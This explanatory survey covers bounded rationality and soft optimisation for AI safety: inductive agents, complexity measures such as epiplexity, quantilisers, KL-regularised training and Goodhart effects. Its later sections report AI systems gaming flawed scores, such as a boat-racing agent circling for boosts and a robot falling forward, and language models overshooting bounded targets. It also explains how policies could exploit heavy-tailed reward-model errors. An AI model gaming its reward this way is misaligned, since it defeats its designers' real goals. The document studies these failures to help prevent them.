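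Prices for sentences don't yet tell an agent what to do. To choose by expected utility, it also needs to know what the options it rejects would have paid, and it never observes that. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid the question by using only the rewards the agent actually receives. The agent faces a long series of decisions. In each it picks an option and estimates the reward, which lies between 0 and 1. A hypothesis has the same form: it recommends an option and "promises" a reward. The agent has to meet two criteria:

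- *No overestimation.* In the long run, the agent's estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- *Coverage.* If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have grounds for rejecting it. It must follow the hypothesis in an endless series of test rounds, in which the rewards fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose that in each round t the agent chooses between a bet and a sure payment. The bet pays 1 if binary digit number 2^t of π is 1, and nothing if it is 0. The sure payment is 0.4 in odd rounds and 0.6 in even ones. By round 100, the digit is far beyond what the agent can compute.

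The hypothesis "take the sure payment" promises exactly that payment, so it never falls short. The agent can therefore reject it only a finite number of times, and from some point on the agent's estimates must be at least 0.4 in odd rounds and 0.6 in even ones. The hypothesis "bet on π" promises 0.49 and earns 0.5 on average if the agent can't predict the digits, so tests will never justify rejecting it either. The same holds for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, so in the limit the agent must estimate at least 0.5 in odd rounds and 0.6 in even ones, an average of 0.55.

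Because the agent must not overestimate, it also has to earn 0.55 on average. Always betting earns 0.5, and so does always taking the sure payment. The agent can reach 0.55 only by betting in nearly all the odd rounds and taking the payment in nearly all the even ones. If a hypothesis predicts 0.9 for betting, the reward falls short by 0.4 per test, so the agent may reject the hypothesis. The agent must keep testing it forever, but can do so rarely enough that its average reward hardly changes.

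The theory also works for a problem that an agent with perfect knowledge cannot solve. One option gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 1 if the agent's program picks the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew both rewards would also know which option it was going to pick, and would then prefer the other one. An agent that meets the two criteria learns to take the 0.5 in nearly every round, because a hypothesis that recommends that option and predicts a reward of 0.5 is always right.

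Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses in every round. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays its bid and keeps the reward, and no hypothesis can bid more than it has. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance that shrinks over time but adds up to infinity, so even a hypothesis with a bad record eventually gets another test. AIXItl accepts a program's estimate only with a proof, whereas this agent relies on a hypothesis's record.

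The auction takes only slightly longer than the slowest hypothesis in the class. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some extra time is necessary because, apart from trivial cases, no agent can meet the criteria for all hypotheses within a given time bound while keeping to that bound itself. The guarantees therefore hold even though the agent is always outside its own hypothesis class.

The criteria constrain the outcome much less when two such agents play each other. The players can settle into cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although each cares only about the current round. But for almost any outcome that gives both players more than they could secure alone, some pair of agents meeting the criteria will converge on it or come arbitrarily close.

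### Agents that can predict one another

Other researchers have kept Bayesian learning and enlarged the hypothesis class until it contains the agent. They use a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if the program consults the oracle. Suppose a program asks whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers yes or no at random with equal probability. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, which avoids the contradiction.

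Meulemans and colleagues used this device to define agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, and proved that these agents have the grain of truth that AIXI lacks. Two such agents can predict each other consistently without an endless regress. Each also learns about similar agents from its own behaviour. An agent playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself can therefore expect the copy to match its choice, so it cooperates.

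Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, showed that a reflective version of Solomonoff induction, the prediction method AIXI uses, can learn a simple rule about part of a world that is otherwise too complex for it. For example, every even bit in a sequence might repeat the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no computable pattern. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this rule if an adversary chooses the odd bits by looking at its predictions. Kusum proves that the reflective version always learns it, as well as any other computable rule that limits some of the probabilities. If the description of the rule plus a fixed constant comes to 100 bits, the expected number of predictions that miss the permitted range by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500, whatever produces the rest of the data.

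### How far are these theories from practical algorithms?

No ordinary program can implement a reflective oracle exactly, although a program can approach one in the limit. AIXItl is computable, but Hutter expects a direct implementation to work only in toy environments, if at all. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) instead makes the calculation computable by allowing only environments whose programs always halt. Another approximation considers a much narrower class of environments and has had some success at simple games such as Pac-Man.

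Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It uses computation inefficiently and doesn't decide what to think about, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) identifies two further limitations that matter more for safety. Logical induction puts no upper bound on what a bounded reasoner can do, and it gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task will need. Making a system safe by capping its computation would require both the bound and the estimate.

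The agents of Oesterheld and colleagues consider only the current reward, so they do not plan ahead. They too may learn very slowly. In the paper's example, hypothesis i receives an allowance of 1/(n · i²) in round n. If the others keep bidding 0.5, the tenth hypothesis will need about 3 × 10²¹ rounds to save enough of its allowance to match them. A larger allowance would shorten the wait but let the agent overestimate by more in the meantime.

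## How is the complexity of a concept measured for a limited reasoner?

Limiting an agent to simple concepts requires a measure of their complexity. The best-known measure is algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, however long that program takes to run. It applies to a concept once the concept is written down, for example as a list of the cases it covers. This measure can be misleading for a reasoner with limited computation, because the shortest program may take too long to run or be too hard to find.

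### Short programs that a limited reasoner cannot use

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the standard definition, in which U is a fixed general-purpose computer and |p| is the length of program p in bits:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string of digits that looks random. Suppose a generator takes 5,000 bits to write down and turns a 128-bit seed into a million binary digits. The algorithmic complexity of those digits is at most about 5,128 bits, so they are extremely simple by this measure. Fewer than one in 2¹⁰⁰ of all million-digit binary strings has a description even 100 bits shorter than the string itself.

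This simplicity is useless to an observer who sees only the digits. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible seeds, and a computer testing a billion billion every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. If the generator is secure, no fast method can tell its output from coin tosses or predict the next digit noticeably better than chance. Nobody has proved that secure generators exist, but modern cryptography depends on them.

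In this example the short program runs quickly but is hard to find. A chess endgame table, which lists whether each position with only a few pieces left is won, drawn or lost, has the opposite problem. As with breaking RSA, a short program can generate the table, but Sunehag points out that running it takes a great deal of computation.

Daylight, Koolen and Vitányi (2008), in *Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences*, proved that for any computable time limit, a constant fraction of all compressible strings cannot be compressed within that limit. They also showed that a time limit can make the shortest description much longer. For some sequences, the first million digits can be described in about 20 bits if time is unlimited, but need at least about 250,000 bits within the time limit.

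Algorithmic complexity is also impossible to compute in general. Gregory Chaitin proved that every formal system of mathematics has a limit, L, and cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity above it, although nearly all long strings do. According to Finzi and colleagues, L is often no more than a few thousand. A designer can prove that a concept is simple by writing a short program for it, but because of this limit usually can't prove that a concept is too complex.

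### Depth, work-bounded complexity and grasp

Sunehag measures the length of a description and the work of using it separately. One fixed reference machine determines the length of the shortest description, C. The work is whatever the system under evaluation has to do, starting from the information it has already stored. Let W(λ) be the least work the system needs to reach a required level of performance when it receives some helpful input of at most λ bits. Three definitions follow:

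- *Computational depth* is the least work when the input can be only slightly longer than the shortest description. With a margin of s extra bits, the depth is W(C + s).
- *Work-bounded complexity* is the length of the shortest input that is enough within a work budget w. In symbols, K(w) is the smallest λ for which W(λ) ≤ w.
- *Grasp* is the set of performance levels the system can reach within a given work budget and a given limit on input.

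Depth here means total work, unlike the serial depth of a language model, which counts only the steps that must happen one after another.

An endgame table has low complexity and high depth. A truly random string has high complexity and low depth, because the shortest program for it more or less contains the string and only has to print it. The pseudorandom digits are low on both, because the generator quickly turns the seed into the digits. Their work-bounded complexity is also low, at about 5,128 bits for any budget that covers one run of the generator. So adding a work budget does not by itself explain why the digits look like noise, because the definition allows the seed as an input and does not count the work of finding it.

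Finding the seed is a separate task, and Sunehag analyses a search of just this form. The system has a test that only one string of n bits passes, and tries the candidates in order. Here the test would run the generator on a candidate seed and compare the result with the observed digits. Each correct bit given as a hint halves the number of candidates. If the right string comes last in the order, the work-bounded complexity for a budget of w tests is

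K(w) = n − ⌊log₂ w⌋

With a 128-bit seed and a budget of one test, the system needs all 128 bits as a hint. With 2⁴⁰ tests, about a trillion, it still needs 88 bits. Given the digits, the seed has a very short description: "try every seed until one works". The seed therefore has low complexity but enormous depth, at least for this search procedure, since a cleverer method might need less work.

### How stored results make a deep task shallow

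An observer who finds the seed can store its 128 bits and predict the generator's next million digits with little work. Sunehag uses the term *work-reducing information* for anything a system retains that lowers the minimum work a task requires, all else equal. *Acquisition depth* is a separate measure of the work needed to obtain that information. A chess program with an endgame table can look up a result almost instantly, however long the table took to build.

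Even very simple tasks can show the effect. Suppose digits arrive one at a time, and after each one the system must report whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. If it starts again from the first digit each time, the nth answer takes n + 1 units of work. If it keeps the previous answer and its place in the sequence, each answer takes 2 units. Over 1,000 digits, keeping this information reduces the total from 501,500 units to 2,000.

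The retained information can also be a short rule. One cellular automaton is a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, each cell adds its right-hand neighbour's value to its own, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. Working out one cell's value after 1,024 steps by direct simulation takes 524,800 updates. Nearly all the terms cancel, though, so the result is the sum of the cell's starting value and that of the cell 1,024 places to its right. A system that has retained this shortcut only has to read along the row to the second cell and add the two values.

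Grasp lets us compare systems with different stored information. On the pseudorandom digits, a system that has the seed predicts perfectly on a small budget. A system without the seed is right about half the time until its budget allows a full search, after which it also predicts perfectly. Sunehag calls this second kind of success *grind*. One system's grasp dominates another's if the first system can reach every level the second can with no more work. Often neither dominates, because one is better on small budgets and the other on large ones.

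Language models usually sample their answers, so comparing them also requires setting a target success rate. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, while a model that succeeds on two in five needs only five. Both models can produce the answer, but the first needs more than four times as many attempts. On Sunehag's account, knowing how to do something always means being able to do it within some budget, so the question of whether a system "has" a concept is incomplete unless it states a budget.

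### Epiplexity

Algorithmic complexity is highest for random noise, which has no pattern to learn. This is a problem for a concept limit, which is meant to restrict the patterns an agent can represent. An older measure called sophistication is meant to exclude the noise. It counts only the description of the simplest set in which the object is a typical member. But it assumes unlimited computation, and Finzi and colleagues show that adding a time limit in the obvious way makes it useless, because one short program, "run the rest of this description and stop when time runs out", then serves as the pattern for every string, and all strings get roughly the same low score.

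They propose *epiplexity*, short for epistemic complexity, which measures the structure that an observer with limited computation can extract from data. It applies to a source of data X rather than to a single string. Consider all programs P that can, within a time limit T, both generate data and calculate the probability of any data they are given. Choose the program P* that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

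The first term is the length of the program. The second is the average number of further bits needed to specify the data, given the program's probabilities. For the best program P*, the first term is the epiplexity and the second is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that looks random to this observer.

A pattern becomes part of P* only if it saves more bits than it takes to describe. Suppose a pattern takes 10,000 bits to describe and saves one bit in every thousand digits. P* leaves it out for a million digits, where it would save only 1,000 bits, but includes it for 100 million digits, where it saves 100,000. So epiplexity usually grows with the amount of data.

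Now suppose someone generates each million-digit string from a new random seed and gives it to the observer. With unlimited computation, the best program contains the generator, tries every seed and assigns equal probability to each result. The epiplexity is about 5,000 bits and the entropy is 128 bits. With limited time, a program can still run the generator to produce similar-looking digits, but it can't calculate the probability of the digits it is given. Finzi and colleagues prove that for n digits the time-bounded entropy is then more than n − 2 − nε and the epiplexity is at most c + nε, where c is a fixed constant and ε is a fast test's negligible advantage in telling the digits from truly random ones. For the observer, the string therefore contains almost a million bits of noise and very little learnable structure.

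This result depends on the seed being chosen at random. If the source always produced the same million digits, P* could contain the seed, and the entropy would be zero. The formal definition, like work-bounded complexity, does not count the work of finding a good program. The practical estimates partly make up for this, because they count the computation used to train a network towards the time limit.

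### What the measurements show

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks. Their simplest estimate adds up how far a network's prediction error is above its final level at each step of training. The total is small for noise, where the error never falls, and for a trivial pattern, where it falls at once. It is large when the error keeps falling for a long time. In a more rigorous method, one network learns from data that another generates, and the estimate is the total information needed to make the learner's predictions match the other network's. This method is two to ten times slower and usually gives lower figures, but both methods rank most datasets similarly.

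Rule 15, rule 30 and rule 54 are cellular automata with equally short programs, so algorithmic complexity hardly distinguishes them. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps of each rule. Rule 15 produces a regular pattern, which the models learned quickly, so both epiplexity and entropy were low. The models made no progress on rule 30, so entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity was negligible. On rule 54 they kept improving slowly, and epiplexity was high.

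Epiplexity also depends on the order of the data. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games, with either the moves or the final board position first. Inferring the moves from the final position is harder than working out the position from the moves, which is straightforward. The data with the position first had higher entropy and epiplexity. After further training, models that had learned from it did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. This is some evidence that epiplexity measures reusable knowledge, though the extra structure a model learns may not be relevant to a given task.

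In a comparison using the same computing budget for each, text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was noise, such as the exact values of pixels.

These figures depend on the kind of network and how well its training was tuned. Finzi and colleagues expect the resulting errors to leave the ranking unchanged when the differences are large. That is good enough for comparing datasets, but not for enforcing an exact limit in bits. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that neither method naturally gives a low-compute signal for each training batch, so it would be hard to use either one to keep a network below a limit while it learns.

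### Why one concept has no single complexity

The table compares the measures on three kinds of data, for an observer whose budget is too small to search for a seed or solve chess endgames completely. The entropy and epiplexity values for the digits assume a fresh random string or seed each time.

| | Random digits | Pseudorandom digits | Chess endgame results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic complexity | High | Low | Low |
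| Computational depth | Low | Low | High |
| Work-bounded complexity | High | Low | Can be high |
| Time-bounded entropy | High | High | Depends on the budget |
| Epiplexity | Very low | Very low | Can be high |

The compute budget can change these results in either direction. Finzi and colleagues ran a small version of the seed search, in which they hid some of the starting cells of rule 30 and trained a model to predict the row four steps later. The compute needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if the model tried every combination of their values. When the model had enough compute, the measured epiplexity rose with the number of hidden cells, because the model had to learn how to infer them.

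In another experiment, more computation eventually made the data simpler. On rule 54, epiplexity first rose with the computing budget, as models learned more about the moving patterns that the rule creates and how they collide. Above a certain budget it fell abruptly, probably because a model could then apply the rule step by step. Chess is similar, because a short program could search every line of play but is not feasible to run, so a practical program needs a network with millions of parameters. Finzi and colleagues regard the abrupt fall as unusual, and expect more computation to reveal more structure in natural data at realistic budgets. Still, limits on computation and on concept complexity can conflict, since a system with less computation may need more complex concepts to do the same task.

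Prior knowledge can matter just as much. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) considers a model that learns about market crises from simulated prices. If the model sees only the prices, it has to discover how crises unfold, which may be a lot to learn. If it also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the same prices can fall sharply. The generator's code would not help with the pseudorandom digits unless the model also had the seed.

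A concept's measured complexity also depends on the reference machine, which sets the programming language for descriptions. If the language has a built-in command for the generator, the description of the digits shrinks from 5,128 bits to little more than 128. In a suitable language, any concept can have a one-word name. Switching between two general-purpose machines changes algorithmic complexity by at most a constant that is the same for every object. A difference of a few thousand bits hardly matters for an object with a complexity of a billion bits, but it can determine whether a small concept falls within a limit.

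Time limits weaken even this guarantee. *On Resource-bounded versions of the van Lambalgen theorem* (2017) notes that no machine running within a fixed time limit can simulate every other machine running within that limit. Translating a description from one machine to another may therefore add time as well as length. Small differences in length can also mean large differences in work. In the seed search, ten more bits of help reduce the work about a thousandfold.

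### What a concept limit has to specify

A rule that an AI system may use only concepts of up to 2,000 bits therefore has no definite meaning. The rule would have to specify the description language and whether the length covers the whole description or only the learnable structure. It would also have to limit the computational work and specify whether that limit includes finding the description. Because stored results can replace work, the rule must list the knowledge, libraries and tools that the system already has. It must also specify which data the concept has to account for, and how accurately.

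For example, a designer might allow a hypothesis only if a program of at most 2,000 bits can compute its predictions within a billion steps, with at most 1% error on a stated set of cases. The program must be written in a named language with a named library. If the library includes the generator, a program containing the right seed could meet these limits and predict the million digits. If the library doesn't include it, the same program takes 5,128 bits, which exceeds the 2,000-bit limit.

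Anyone can check a program submitted under this rule by running it. Showing that no program qualifies is much harder, because there are about 2²⁰⁰¹ candidates of up to 2,000 bits. A qualifying program shows only that the hypothesis has a short description, and a neural network that makes the same predictions may represent it in a quite different form. People may also find a concept hard to understand even if its description is short, so a limit meant to keep a system intelligible would have to rank concepts by how easily people understand them.

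## How can the strength of optimisation be limited?

A concept limit restricts the plans a system can describe, but not how hard it searches them for a high score. A system limited to simple concepts can still compare millions of plans and choose the one with the most inflated score. Methods that restrict this selection are called *soft optimisation*. Most of them start from a base distribution over actions that the designers trust to be fairly safe, and limit how far the system can depart from it. The base distribution might be a model of what competent people would do in the same position.

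### Why the highest score is usually too high

Suppose a plan's score U is its true value V plus an error X. Ranking plans by U favours those with a high X as well as those with a high V. If V and X are independent and have the same bell-shaped distribution, with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans will score about 4.6 on average. Only about half of that will be true value. The rest will be error, even though the errors average zero across all the plans.

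The winning plan here is still much better than a typical plan, so an inflated score is not harmful in itself. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the Goodhart effect depends critically on the tail of the error, or how quickly larger errors become rarer. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows.

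Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x², for any x above 1, while true values still follow a bell curve. A true value above 10 is then rarer than one in 10²², while an error above 10 occurs in one plan in 100. Almost every plan that scores above 10 therefore does so because of its error. These plans have an average true value of about 0.2, and plans that score above 100 have an average of about 0.02. If the errors also followed a bell curve, plans scoring above 10 would have an average true value of about 5.

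In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this result for errors that are independent of true value. If the errors are heavy-tailed and true values are not, raising the required score eventually brings the average true value back to that of an unselected plan. If the errors have sufficiently light tails and true value has no upper limit, the average true value rises without limit.

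"Catastrophic" here means that the selection achieves nothing. The outcome can be worse if a high score comes at the expense of the real goal. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the example of a system that learned to play a boat-racing game. It went round in a small circle, hitting the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race.

### Quantilisers

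Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI alignment. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantiliser as an agent that ranks possible actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution over actions. When q = 1, it samples from the whole base distribution, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser.

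Let γ(a) be the probability of action a under the base, and P(a) its probability under the quantiliser. Then

P(a) = γ(a)/q if a is in the top fraction, and 0 if it is not

An action on the boundary gets whatever probability is left over. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base. Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does. Nobody needs to know what c is, as long as it is never negative. Multiplying each action's harm by its probability and adding up gives

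Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a)c(a)

The quantiliser's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the base's. If the base picks a disastrous plan once in a million decisions, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 picks one at most once in 10,000. It reaches that limit only if all the disastrous plans are in the top 1%. If a disastrous plan had the highest score, a maximiser would pick it every time.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee has a higher expected utility. If a strategy made some action more than 1/q times as likely as before, its expected harm would exceed the limit if that action were the only harmful one, so no permitted strategy can do this. The best permitted strategy is a quantiliser, which starts with the highest-scoring actions and gives each as much probability as the factor 1/q allows until the total reaches 1.

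Carey's version of the guarantee helps a designer choose q. Suppose the score never underestimates an action's true value, and overestimates it by an average of k across the base distribution. The quantiliser's expected true value is then at least the average score of the top fraction, minus k/q. If scores run evenly from 0 to 100 and k is 0.5, the results are as follows:

| q | Average score | Allowance for error | Guaranteed true value |
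|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 50 | 49.5 |

Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the score a little but nearly halves the guarantee. A more accurate score would justify stronger optimisation. If better measurement reduced k to 0.005, the best choice would be q = 0.01, with a guarantee of 99.

### Trading utility against distance from a default

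A quantiliser has a sharp cut-off, but a designer can also make departures from the base gradually more expensive. The usual measure of distance is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

D(P‖γ) = Σ P(a) · ln(P(a)/γ(a))

KL divergence is measured in nats and is zero when the two distributions are the same. Each action a quantiliser can take is 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, so the quantiliser's KL divergence from the base is ln(1/q), or 4.61 nats for q = 0.01.

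Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, reach this measure from a model of search. An agent draws options at random until one falls in a target set. If the target has probability p, the search takes 1/p draws on average. Ortega and colleagues want the cost of a decision to depend only on p, to rise as p falls, and to add up over stages. Narrowing the options to one in ten, and then to one in a hundred of those, must cost the same as narrowing them to one in a thousand directly. Only a logarithm has these properties, so the cost is (1/α) · ln(1/p) for some positive number α. They go on to derive what the agent should maximise:

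Σ P(a)U(a) − (1/α) · D(P‖γ)

The first term is expected utility, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the default policy γ. The best P gives each action a probability proportional to γ(a) · e^(αU(a)). At α = 0 the agent follows its default policy, and as α grows its behaviour approaches that of a maximiser.

An agent can make these choices through a search that resembles satisficing with a random standard. It draws an option from its default and accepts it with probability e^(α(U − U*)), where U* is the highest possible utility. If it rejects the option, it draws again. Ortega and colleagues simulated such a search with a million options, whose utilities were the squares of evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. Under this rule, an agent with α = 10 inspects about 19 options on average and gets a utility of 0.89. With α = 100, it inspects about 199 and gets 0.99. These numbers would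 be nearly the same with a billion options.

The theory describes agents with limited resources, but its KL term does not directly limit running time or memory. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011), an earlier statement of the theory, leaves the KL term's relation to both for future work. An agent that draws options at random needs about a billion draws to find a one-in-a-billion plan, but a better search method may find it quickly. With such a method, slower hardware would do little to limit optimisation, whereas a KL limit would still apply.

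Developers already use the same formula to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict people's ratings, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A penalty of β times the KL divergence keeps the language model close to its earlier version, so β corresponds to 1/α. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) relates β to quantiles when a response's reward is its rank among the earlier model's responses. With β = 0.1, the top 23% of responses become more likely. That share falls to 5% with β = 0.01 and 1% with β = 0.001.

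### Best-of-n selection

A simpler method is to draw n responses from the base model and keep the one with the highest score. The KL divergence of this method from the base model is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.62 nats for n = 100. Researchers often give this formula as the exact value, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound. For example, if a model has only two equally likely responses, the best of 100 is almost certain to be the better one, and the true divergence is about 0.69 nats. The formula is close to exact when the model is unlikely to produce the same response twice.

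Like the quantiliser, best-of-n selection guarantees a limit on how much it can raise the probability of disaster. It can choose a disastrous response only if one is among the n draws, so disaster is at most n times as likely as in a single draw from the base. The table compares the two methods by KL divergence, the average percentile of the chosen response among the base's responses, and the largest factor by which they can raise any response's probability.

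| | KL divergence | Average percentile | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiliser, q = 0.01 | 4.61 | 99.5 | 100 |
| Best of 100 | At most 3.62 | 99.0 | 100 |
| Best of 199 | At most 4.30 | 99.5 | 199 |

For the same limit on harm, the quantiliser gets a higher average rank than best-of-100, which follows from Taylor's theorem on quantilisers. Best-of-199 matches the quantiliser's average rank with a lower KL divergence, but its worst-case probability of disaster is twice as high.

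The two measures give different results because KL divergence is an average, which can stay low even when one rare action becomes far more likely. Suppose again that the base picks a disastrous plan once in a million decisions, and that a designer caps the KL divergence at 4.61 nats. A policy within the cap can pick the disastrous plan about 38% of the time. The quantiliser has the same KL divergence but picks a disastrous plan at most 0.01% of the time.

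A designer worried about rare disasters should therefore limit the largest factor directly. *Rényi divergences* are a family of measures that includes KL divergence. They have a parameter called the order, and higher orders give more weight to the largest factors. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists bounds on these divergences for best-of-n selection. For n = 100, the bound rises from 3.62 for KL divergence towards 4.61 as the order increases without limit, while the quantiliser's divergence is 4.61 at every order.

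### How heavy-tailed errors defeat a KL limit

A KL limit is also weak against heavy-tailed errors. In the earlier case, where the error exceeds x with probability 1/x², the base produces an error of at least 1,000 with probability one in a million, and errors that large average 2,000. A policy could make all such responses more likely by the same factor, so that they appear 1% of the time, and otherwise behave like the base. Its average reward would be about 20 points higher than the base's, with a KL divergence of only about 0.08 nats.

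Only one response in 10¹² has an error of at least a million, but these errors average two million, so the policy can gain the same 20 points by producing one in every 100,000 responses. The KL divergence then falls to about 0.00015 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy has an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. If the probability of an error of at least x fell off like e^(−x) instead, the first policy would have a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

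The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that both the reward and the divergence are more likely to grow during ordinary training, so true value may still improve. They prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, weakening the KL penalty raises true value without limit. They worry more about a hard cap on the KL divergence, because once the average reward is large, a policy under a cap may gain more by making its rare errors more extreme than by keeping its ordinary responses good.

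One remedy is a reward with an upper limit, such as a response's rank. The limit has to apply to each response. If it applies only to the average, rare extreme errors can supply nearly all the available reward while the rest of the behaviour returns to the base. A quantiliser also gains little when errors are heavy-tailed, because errors will make up most of its top fraction, though its limit on harm still holds.

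### Experiments on overoptimisation

Kwa and colleagues credit Gao and colleagues (2023) with introducing the term "overoptimization" for the point where increasing the measured reward makes performance on the true objective worse. In that early work on language models, this happened when the KL divergence grew too large during training.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to find out whether heavy tails could be the cause. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model looked roughly bell-shaped. The researchers also searched for text that this model would give an extreme score. A policy that used the highest-scoring text from the search in 1% of its responses would gain less than 0.03 points of reward, at a KL divergence of about 13 nats. These reward models therefore appear light-tailed, which suggests that their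 errors are too.

This is encouraging for KL limits, but the evidence is limited. Both models are small by current standards, and in practice a reward model's errors are probably not independent of true value. Many real-world quantities are heavy-tailed, so an agent with a reward based on money or downloads, for example, could face much larger errors than a chatbot scored on its answers.

Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately flawed score. One task was to drive a car out of a valley to a finish line, with points for being far to the right. Another was to make a one-legged robot hop forward, with points for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which trapping the ball between two bumpers earned points the designer did not want to award. The base was a set of people's recorded attempts, between 380 and 3,835 for each task.

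The systems that maximised the flawed score exploited it in all three tasks. For example, the car stayed on the right-hand hill, and the robot leaned forward and fell over. The quantilisers did better than the maximisers every time. With q = 0.01 the quantiliser also clearly beat plain imitation of the recorded attempts at hopping, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation at the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. A quantiliser trained on the top fraction of a few hundred recordings has few examples to learn from, and it only approximates the ideal one.

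### Goals with a target

Another approach is to give the system a bounded goal without limiting its search. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives an example based on the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. A broomstick has to fill a cauldron by one o'clock, and its utility is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full and 0 otherwise. Like the agent that wants to win a single game of chess, the broomstick can never be quite certain of success, so if it maximises expected utility, it keeps adding buckets of water and floods the workshop.

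A satisficing broomstick accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95, so it has no reason to keep adding water once it has found such a plan. But flooding the workshop also meets this threshold, and the rule doesn't favour modest plans over extreme ones. Arbital adds that the parts of the system need bounded goals too. A component that tries to save as much memory as possible can keep optimising without limit, even if the system's main goal is bounded.

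How dangerous the satisficer is depends on how it finds its plan. If it picks at random among the acceptable plans in a base distribution, it is a quantiliser with q equal to the fraction of plans that are acceptable. If half the plans fill the cauldron, the expected harm is at most twice that of picking from the whole base distribution. If only one plan in a million reaches the target, the expected harm can be up to a million times as high. A fixed q therefore sets a fixed limit on this multiple, while the limit for a fixed target depends on what fraction of plans reach it.

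A satisficer might also delegate its task to a maximiser, since maximising is an effective way to reach a target. MIRI replies that a quantiliser can avoid this if building a maximiser is bizarre under its base distribution. This works only if the base distribution gives that action a tiny probability, which is less obvious when people routinely delegate work to powerful AI agents.

Language models may not keep to a bounded goal. In *BioBlue* (2025, revised February 2026), Pihlakas and Kuriakose put models in simple simulations that run for many steps. Some tasks reward a model for keeping a quantity near a target, much as a body maintains its temperature, so too much is as bad as too little. The model sees its reward after every step.

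Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, report that two models could usually hold a single quantity at its target. With two independent quantities, both models often started well and then pushed one quantity far past its target, sometimes while ignoring the other. One model began to increase its consumption at each step. The models seldom recovered afterwards, although their context windows were far from full.

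In another task, the models collected two goods, and each extra unit of a good was worth less than the last. The best strategy was to collect some of both, but the models often collected only one. An explicit hint to balance the two helped considerably, though some runs still failed.

These failures differ from the Goodhart effect because the score correctly penalised excess, so the models lowered their own reward by maximising. Pihlakas and colleagues suggest that the models may copy the pattern of their recent actions, or fall back on an assumption from training that more is better. Neither explanation has direct evidence yet, and the study tested only two models in very simple settings. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that a system will behave moderately just because its instructions describe a moderate goal.

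### Unsafe bases, repeated decisions and lost performance

A quantiliser's guarantee depends on how safe its base is. If the base causes a disaster once in 50 decisions, q = 0.01 guarantees nothing, because the upper limit on the chance of disaster is 100 times one in 50, which is more than 1. A language model that has learned from fiction as well as fact may also give dramatic schemes a higher probability than real people would. But designers can test the base before they apply any optimisation, and choose q accordingly. This works well for common harms but is slow for rare ones, since testers would need about three million trials without a disaster to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million.

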